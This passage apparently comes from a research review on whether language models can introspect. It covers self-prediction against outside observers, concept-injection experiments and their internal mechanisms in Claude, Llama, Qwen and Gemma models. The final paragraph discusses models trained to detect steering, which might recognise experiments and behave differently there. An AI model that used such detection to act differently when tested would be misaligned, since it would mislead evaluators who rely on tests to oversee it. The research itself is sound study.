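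In the task the researchers studied most closely, the explainer had to describe a direction in the target's activations. If a direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good description would be "city names". The researchers inserted the direction's vector into the explainer's input, as if it were a word, and asked what kind of text activates it. They trained the explainers on directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that isolates directions likely to have a single meaning, then tested them on new directions of this kind and on complete activations from ordinary text.

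The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below measure how well each explainer's descriptions predicted real activation patterns for the complete activations, with 100 being a perfect score.

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained as an assistant | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, a model from another company | 21.1 |
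| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 12.6 |
| The same 70B model, with a pretrained translation step | 33.8 |
| Looking up the most similar direction in the training data | 38.9 |

The target model beat a much larger model from its own family and a model from another family, both of which did worse than looking up the nearest example. The gap was smaller on new directions of the kind used in training, where the target scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on a scale of similarity to the correct description.

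"Privileged access" is a slightly misleading name for this advantage, because every explainer received the vector itself. The target had no extra information, but it already used vectors of this form in its own processing. Much of the 70B model's difficulty was in translating the target's vectors into its own format, since its score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 after the researchers pretrained a step to do this. The earlier Llama 3 8B did as well as the target, which supports Song and colleagues' argument about similarity. Li and colleagues themselves report that explainers do better the more they resemble the target.

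In another task, the explainer predicted what would happen if researchers replaced part of the target's activations, for instance by inserting activations from "Rome is the capital of" while the target processed "Paris is the capital of". In the last task, the target answered a question whose prompt included a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted whether the answer would change without it. For this task the explainer received only text, as in the 2024 experiment. Li and colleagues report signs of an own-model advantage in all three tasks.

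Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, while the correct answers used in training describe it as it was before. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested whether the explanations fit the original model or the changed one. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B with hints, the researchers kept updating the training answers so that a chosen share of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. The explanations matched the current behaviour better than the original behaviour when at least 70% of the answers agreed, but matched neither well when 60% or fewer did. The test compared the model with its own past, so it leaves open whether an outside observer could follow the change equally well.

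### Behaviours found in ordinary use

Planted hints are convenient because the experimenter knows the likely cause in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. They ran a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviours, proposed causes for them and tested these by editing the prompt and sampling again.

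For example, one user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the rounded result is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

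Each such experiment gives a question with a known answer, in this case whether Gemma's description would change if the inputs were renamed. Karvonen and colleagues counted "yes" as correct if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Wrong guesses also make good questions, because they were plausible enough for a capable model to test.

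Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions about its own behaviour, and a much larger Qwen model on about 40,000. Both improved on new behaviours, including ones from a different source of prompts, and on planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user described a moral dispute and added an opinion about who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that it would change its verdict without the user's opinion, so it was right half of the time. After training, its accuracy was about 87%: it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and gave false alarms in 9% of the others. On exam questions with planted hints, its accuracy was only 65%. The previous attempts that Karvonen and colleagues know of had generalised only narrowly, for instance from one format of hint to another.

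Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23,944 questions about themselves, and trained a second copy of each on the same number of questions about the other model. In both directions, the copy trained on the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did, so the models may have learned to predict themselves without any privileged access.

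Training may have changed the targets so much that they were no longer describing themselves. To check this, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B under a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions were no better. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the transcript and no training on these questions, did about as well as the trained models. This suggests that much of the information useful for prediction is already in the text.

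They also gave Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's activations. Its score for predicting Gemma's behaviour was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly mentioned the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Either the activations don't contain the causal relationship in a usable form, or these tools can't extract it.

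### Further negative findings

Zeng and colleagues, who rewarded models for answering questions about their own behaviour, also had a Llama model and a Qwen model explain each other's behaviour. Neither model consistently explained its own behaviour better than the other model did, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would show various behaviours in an evaluation. When the models were given a record of their earlier measured behaviour, their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better at using such records, but the result suggests that any self-knowledge the models had was not enough to offset that advantage.

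*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. It notes that models trained to explain activations usually work better if they start as copies of the model they explain, which fits the results of Li and colleagues. But it also cites work from 2026 showing that standard tests of this ability can be passed without any access to the target model's internals. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the explainer read anything from the activations.

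### Why the results disagree

| Subject of the reports | Models | Trained to report | Outsider | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a short answer (2024) | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and others | Yes | Another model trained on the same records | 13–17 points in the main comparisons |
| Grammar and next words | 21 open models | No | The other models, including near-copies | None beyond similarity |
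| Temperature | Four GPT and Gemini models | No | The other three | None, with accuracy at chance |
| Reasons for a judgment | Three models from each of five families | No | Models from other families | 1.7–4.3 points |
| Meaning of activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Four other models | Large over distant models, none over an earlier version |
| Effect of a planted hint | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Each other | Yes |
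| Effect of an edit to an ordinary prompt | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Each other | None |
| Checkable questions about behaviour | A Llama and a Qwen model | Yes | Each other | Not consistent |

Model size explains little of the difference between the studies' results. The grammar study included a model with 405 billion weights, and its result did not change when the researchers looked only at the largest models. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in their own test of a pair of 8-billion-weight models, but they note that Li and colleagues had found one with hints in the same pair.

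Training doesn't explain the different results either, since Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage without it, while Zeng and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues found no reliable advantage with it. The amount of training might still matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can use any private information, and that this takes longer when the questions are more varied. If so, the self-trained model should outperform the outside observer given enough examples. Researchers could test this by continuing the same experiment.

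Similarity explains several of the positive results well. Binder and colleagues, like Mayne and colleagues, used only outsiders that were quite different from the target, so a near-copy might have done as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues did include a close relative in the activation task, and the target's advantage over it disappeared. But similarity can't explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage, because Qwen and Llama are no more alike in their study than in the study with hints.

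Whether a model has an advantage over an outside observer probably depends most on the kind of fact being predicted. When Llama predicts the second letter of its own answer, the answer depends on habits that an outsider knows only from examples. In the randomNum case, the misleading names are in the prompt and the mistake is in the response, so an outsider can read both. Gemma would gain an advantage only by working out how a long response would change under a different prompt, and in 2024 models mostly failed to predict properties of their own longer answers. Temperature leaves no trace in the network, and all capable models share much of their knowledge of English grammar.

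This fits Lindsey's view that a model's advantage over an outside observer comes from the model's own learned abstractions. If so, an observer with the same abstractions should do equally well, as Llama 3 8B did, and the advantage should be greatest where models differ in ways that don't show in the text.

Hints are the hardest case for this account to explain. Li and colleagues found an advantage with hints, but in 2024 GPT-4o had predicted whether Llama would give in to a user's challenge at least as well as Llama could. Karvonen and colleagues treat that as an earlier test with hints and think the effect may be fragile. A more informative test would add a model closely related to the target as a third predictor and use both hints and ordinary edits. If the related model matched the target on hints and both beat the unrelated model, similarity would explain the advantage. If only the target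 did well, the case for privileged access would be much stronger than it is in any of these studies.

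## 2025–2026: Whether models notice changes made to their activations

In the comparisons with outside observers, nobody knew which internal state, if any, a model had used for its answer. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the state. Researchers add a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. The prompt is the same with and without the vector, so an observer who reads only the prompt can't tell the two cases apart. If the model's answers reliably differ between the two cases, the vector must be the cause.

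Earlier tests that used activations lacked this advantage. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. But the two groups also differed in meaning. When Singh and colleagues re-examined the test, a simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, matched or beat the model. When they used groups unrelated to meaning, the model did barely better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

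### How to inject a concept

Lindsey introduced concept injection in October 2025 and published a paper version in January 2026. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. To make a vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations h at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

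v_bread = h_bread − average of h_w over other words w.

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as a user asking for information. He then used the result as a steering vector of strength α, at the same layer, while the model processed a different conversation:

h_new = h + α v_bread.

In this second conversation, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. The model replies "Ok". He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the answer.

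A trial counts as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, names the right concept, and reports an injection before it mentions the concept. In one failed trial with "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. It could have inferred the injection from the out-of-place word it had just written.

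### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of an internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the state itself causes the description.
- Internality: it does so inside the network, not through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

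Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly. The experimenter knows what he injected, can compare trials with and without it, and can check whether the model reported it before writing any word that could have revealed it. The fourth criterion is harder to test, because injecting a vector also makes the model more likely to say the concept's name. So Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, not just what it is thinking about. He argues that to answer "yes", the model must first have registered something about its state, even if only that it was unusual. He treats this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

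### How often Claude models noticed

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey shows the other models' exact rates only in charts, but the overall pattern is clear:

| Claude models | Correct detection | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
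| Seven older released models | Lower, with no steady rise with ability | None in 100 trials |
| Unreleased versions trained to avoid refusals | Varied, but clearly above false alarms for three of them | Sometimes frequent |
| Models with pretraining only | No higher than false alarms | Fairly frequent |

The absence of false alarms is what makes a rate of 20% interesting, since a model that guessed would sometimes report an injection that never happened. (With none in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

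But most trials failed. Weak injections usually had no visible effect, and strong ones dominated the answer. With a strong "dust" vector, for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the vector influenced the text without the model reporting it. In one case, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

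The model might have claimed to detect a thought only because this let it mention the injected concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Removing the explanation from the prompt had a much larger effect. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers (4%) suggested that it had recognised the concept.

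### Words that the model did not choose

A developer can write part of an assistant's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey used prefilling to test whether a model uses its earlier states without being asked to introspect. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

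But if he injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intentional and made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Injecting a vector for another word did not have the same effect, nor did injecting the "bread" vector only after the prefilled reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared.

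Lindsey thinks the model compared the word with what it had been about to say. But the vector might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, which rules out a gross misreading but not a change in what the model associated with the sentence. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the best layer for detecting injected thoughts was later, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

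Two further experiments separated a model's "thoughts" from its text. In one, Lindsey injected a concept into models' activations over a sentence, and the models could both name the concept and copy the sentence correctly. In the other, he told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and their activations moved towards the "aquariums" vector. The shift was smaller when he told them not to think about aquariums, but usually still larger than for words he had not mentioned.

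### A general push towards "yes"

To check whether an injected vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". Injections did not produce more "yes" answers.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that none of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection of injected vectors was specific to the question about injected thoughts. They injected vectors while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected a thought there, and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96, or odds of about 52 to 1. The strongest injection at the earliest layer reduced that lead by 3.19, to odds of about 2 to 1. Counting any shift towards "yes" as detection, the model was 97.3% accurate. But the same injection also shifted its scores towards "yes" by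 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

Hahami and colleagues then designed tasks in which a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector during one of them, and had it complete a statement about which sentence contained the injected thought. The model identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vectors in later layers.

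So even this small model had usable information about the injection, though its yes-or-no answers did not reveal it. The results don't show that the model understood the question as one about its own state. The altered sentence may stand out from the other nine, and the model might also pick it if asked which one was odd. An injection in the earliest layers is also similar to changing the words the model reads.

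In larger models, the push towards "yes" seems to explain some of the results but not all. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little sign that injections pushed the models towards "yes" on plain factual questions. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of the false claims. That difference is the best evidence that its reports reflect more than a willingness to say "yes", but its agreement with false claims means that the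 raw detection rates are too high to take at face value.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate counts trials in which the model both reports an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these two abilities have different causes. They think the model detects that something is unusual but has no internal access to what it is, and that it names the concept correctly only because the injected vector makes it talk about that concept.

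The experiments used 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the right concept. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials that had none.

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen also says "apple" with 97% probability when the prompt is "Name a word". If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "milk" or "sugar" for "bread", and something quite different for "volcanoes".

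Three further experiments changed one ability more than the other:

- The researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept that they were about to inject. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Its detection rate barely changed, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
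- They recorded when the guesses appeared. Wrong ones came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. If the model had known the concept when it reported the injection, there would be no reason for correct guesses to come later.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Latent Introspection* (2026), in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts early in a conversation and removed the vector before the model answered. They could still recover up to 1.66 bits about which concept it was. Identifying one of nine concepts perfectly takes 3.17 bits, so 1.66 is roughly enough to narrow the nine down to three. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a vector can leave lasting effects, including a tendency to prefer the concept's name, without the model recognising them. Either these effects or recognition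 could produce the 1.66 bits.

This doesn't refute Lindsey, who also found the detection more interesting than the naming and allowed that a model might detect only that its state was unusual. But it changes what a successful trial shows. When Opus 4.1 outputs a statement that it detects a thought about constellations, the claim of detection may be a report on its state, while the topic it names may be an effect of the vector.

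### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

A prompt can also put a model in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which they do not intervene on the activations but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept. A model that monitors its activations for interference should not confuse this with an injection.

The researchers used open models because Claude's activations are accessible only inside Anthropic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, and by this measure Llama would be better at introspection than the Claude model he tested. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. This alone is weak evidence against introspection, because the models could only answer that a thought had been injected or that nothing was unusual, and neither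 answer describes the gaslight prompt well. The researchers therefore added the option of reporting a manipulated prompt. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test but failed this one.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism, so they disagree mainly about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues argue that it does, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

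The gaslight result alone doesn't settle this, because a model could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, as Singh and colleagues accept. Someone can know that she is dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it. Their deeper objection is that a very simple mechanism could pass the test. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but it would not represent that state in any interesting sense. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other representations, and they think researchers will have to look inside models to find it.

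### What produces the "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was the first detailed study of what happens inside a model when it notices a change to its activations. Lindsey was on the team, so the study is not a fully independent check. The team worked mostly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, and first examined when in training the ability appears.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detection with an injection | False alarms |
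|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant, injection strength 4 | About 39% | 0% |
| Assistant, injection strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without its refusal direction, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model reported injected thoughts about equally often whether or not there was one. Versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved during training showed that it learned to distinguish the two cases through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and not through fine-tuning on good answers. DPO had this effect with every type of training data that the team tried, although none of the training was about injected thoughts.

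To find the mechanism, the team used transcoders, which approximate a part of the network with many separate features that are easier to interpret. They found two groups of features:

- Gate features promote the answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and injections tend to suppress them.
- Evidence carriers respond to injections in particular directions and suppress the gates. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic in informal text.

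When the team restored the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their activity from an injected run without injecting anything, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them was essential. Removing them all roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

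The model therefore says "no" by default, and an injection can switch that default off. This resembles the push towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found, but Macar and colleagues argue that a single "yes" direction can't explain the effect. They subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result, then injected its opposite. If only one direction led to "yes", at most one of these injections should have made the model say "yes". For pairs of easily detected concepts, both did 23.3% of the time.

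However, the gates do not seem specific to introspection, since many of them respond to text in which someone is about to answer a question negatively. Losing this default of answering "no" may matter little when the question is whether 1 + 1 = 3, because the model has plenty of other reasons to say "no", but it may matter more for questions about the model's experiences. That could explain why Qwen sometimes claimed to have hands after an injection.

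Assistants also learn in training to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of their ability to detect injected ones. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals raised detection roughly sixfold but also caused some false alarms. The team also trained a single vector, added to every prompt, on correct answers to the question about injected thoughts. On 100 new concepts, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of detecting and naming the concept by 54.7, still with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly strengthens an existing ability, partly because it helped even when they injected the concept later in the network than the vector. According to their summary of *Latent Introspection*, adding accurate information about how introspection might work to a Qwen model's prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Opus 4.1 might therefore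 do better than the 20% that Lindsey found if it had more training or a different prompt.

### Which of ten positions changed

Zou and colleagues designed a test in September 2026 that avoids several of these difficulties. A prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". They read the answer from the model's scores for the first token, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a clue, and no second model has to judge the answer. Because the answer is a label or "none", a bias towards "yes" doesn't help the model answer correctly. The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order, and averaged the results over all six versions.

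| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

The results for unaltered prompts are weaker than the averages suggest. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" for only 13% of unaltered prompts and reported a change in the rest. With shuffled number words, Gemma was right half the time. Each figure is based on only 30 prompts. A model can thus have useful information about where a change occurred and still be unreliable at detecting whether one occurred, which is what would matter to a developer.

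Two controls make simpler explanations less likely. When the researchers wrote the concept's name at one of the ten positions instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked that position, so they were not just detecting an unexpected word. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so size alone doesn't explain the results, and any anomaly detector these models have doesn't respond to every large disturbance.

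The researchers then looked for the attention heads involved, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads. These influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position.

They tested this division by combining runs. Starting from an unaltered prompt, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another test, they restored the gate heads' normal outputs during an injection. The models then mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still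 had the information about the position.

Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much and that detection depended mainly on the parts of the network that process each token separately. The difference in tasks may explain the different results. Their injection was still present when the model began its answer, whereas in the ten-position test attention heads have to carry the information there from an earlier word. Both studies still found one mechanism that controls whether the model reports a change and another that supplies the details. This fits the behaviour that Lederman and Mahowald observed, but it does not yet show the separate monitoring process that Singh and colleagues asked for, because the heads could pass on a signal that something is out of place without representing it as a fact about the model.

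### Which states a model can put into words

All of these studies found that models notice some concepts far more often than others. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues measured detection rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with ones they located poorly. The two groups caused changes of almost the same size in the gate heads, differing by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. The changes differed more, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, in how well they matched the patterns the heads respond to. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends partly on whether it has components suited to detecting it.

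In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, again including Lindsey, published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, which addresses the broader question of which internal representations a model can put into words. The title refers to a psychological theory in which most mental processing is specialised and separate, while a small part of its content becomes available to many processes at once, including speech. If language models are organised similarly, they could report only this widely available content, so even accurate reports would leave out the rest of their processing.

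Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept's vector pushed the model towards the concept's name. Vectors with a stronger push also tended to lie further in the direction that separates detected concepts from undetected ones, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Concepts that have a convenient word may therefore be easier to notice. If so, experiments that use vectors for single English words would overestimate how much of its internal state a model can report.

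### From injected thoughts to ordinary dispositions

Lindsey presents concept injection as a way to check claims from earlier research on self-prediction and fine-tuned dispositions, most of which had not examined activations. There are also personal links between the earlier and newer research. Owain Evans, Robert Long and Harvey Lederman commented on drafts of Lindsey's paper. Atticus Wang had shown that one trained vector can make a model both take risks and call itself a risk-taker. He later joined Macar's team, which cites that result as a reason for training its own vector.

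Lindsey suggests that models' knowledge of their dispositions comes at least partly from a mechanism like the one in his experiments. Macar and colleagues say only that the mechanisms may be related. Their more cautious claim is better supported, because a model may not need to notice anything about its activations to call itself a risk-taker. An active concept of risk could produce both its risky bets and its description of itself.

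Models also seem to notice an injected vector only when it is out of place. The evidence carriers and gates respond when activations differ from what the conversation would normally produce. A lasting disposition is part of what the model normally produces, so this mechanism would not detect it even if it worked perfectly. For instance, if an assistant has been overconfident throughout its training, its overconfidence would not register as a change.

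It is less clear whether a model would notice a fine-tuned disposition, because fine-tuning may add a constant vector to a model whose anomaly detector developed earlier. Researchers could test this by asking a model with a trained risk vector whether it detects an injected thought. If it calls itself a risk-taker but detects nothing, describing a disposition and detecting a change to activations are probably separate abilities. A "yes" alone would not show that the model can tell what the disposition is, which models often get wrong.

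Lindsey suggests that future injection experiments might cover propensities and preferences, but Lederman and Mahowald warn that self-knowledge of preferences may work differently. It is also unclear whether newer commercial models do better, because Lindsey tested none more recent than Opus 4.1 and the replications used open models.

The ability to detect steering already matters for safety testing. Researchers often use steering to study how a model would behave under different conditions, assuming the model can't tell it is being steered. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy on new concepts. A model that can do this might recognise that it is in an experiment, and its behaviour there would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.
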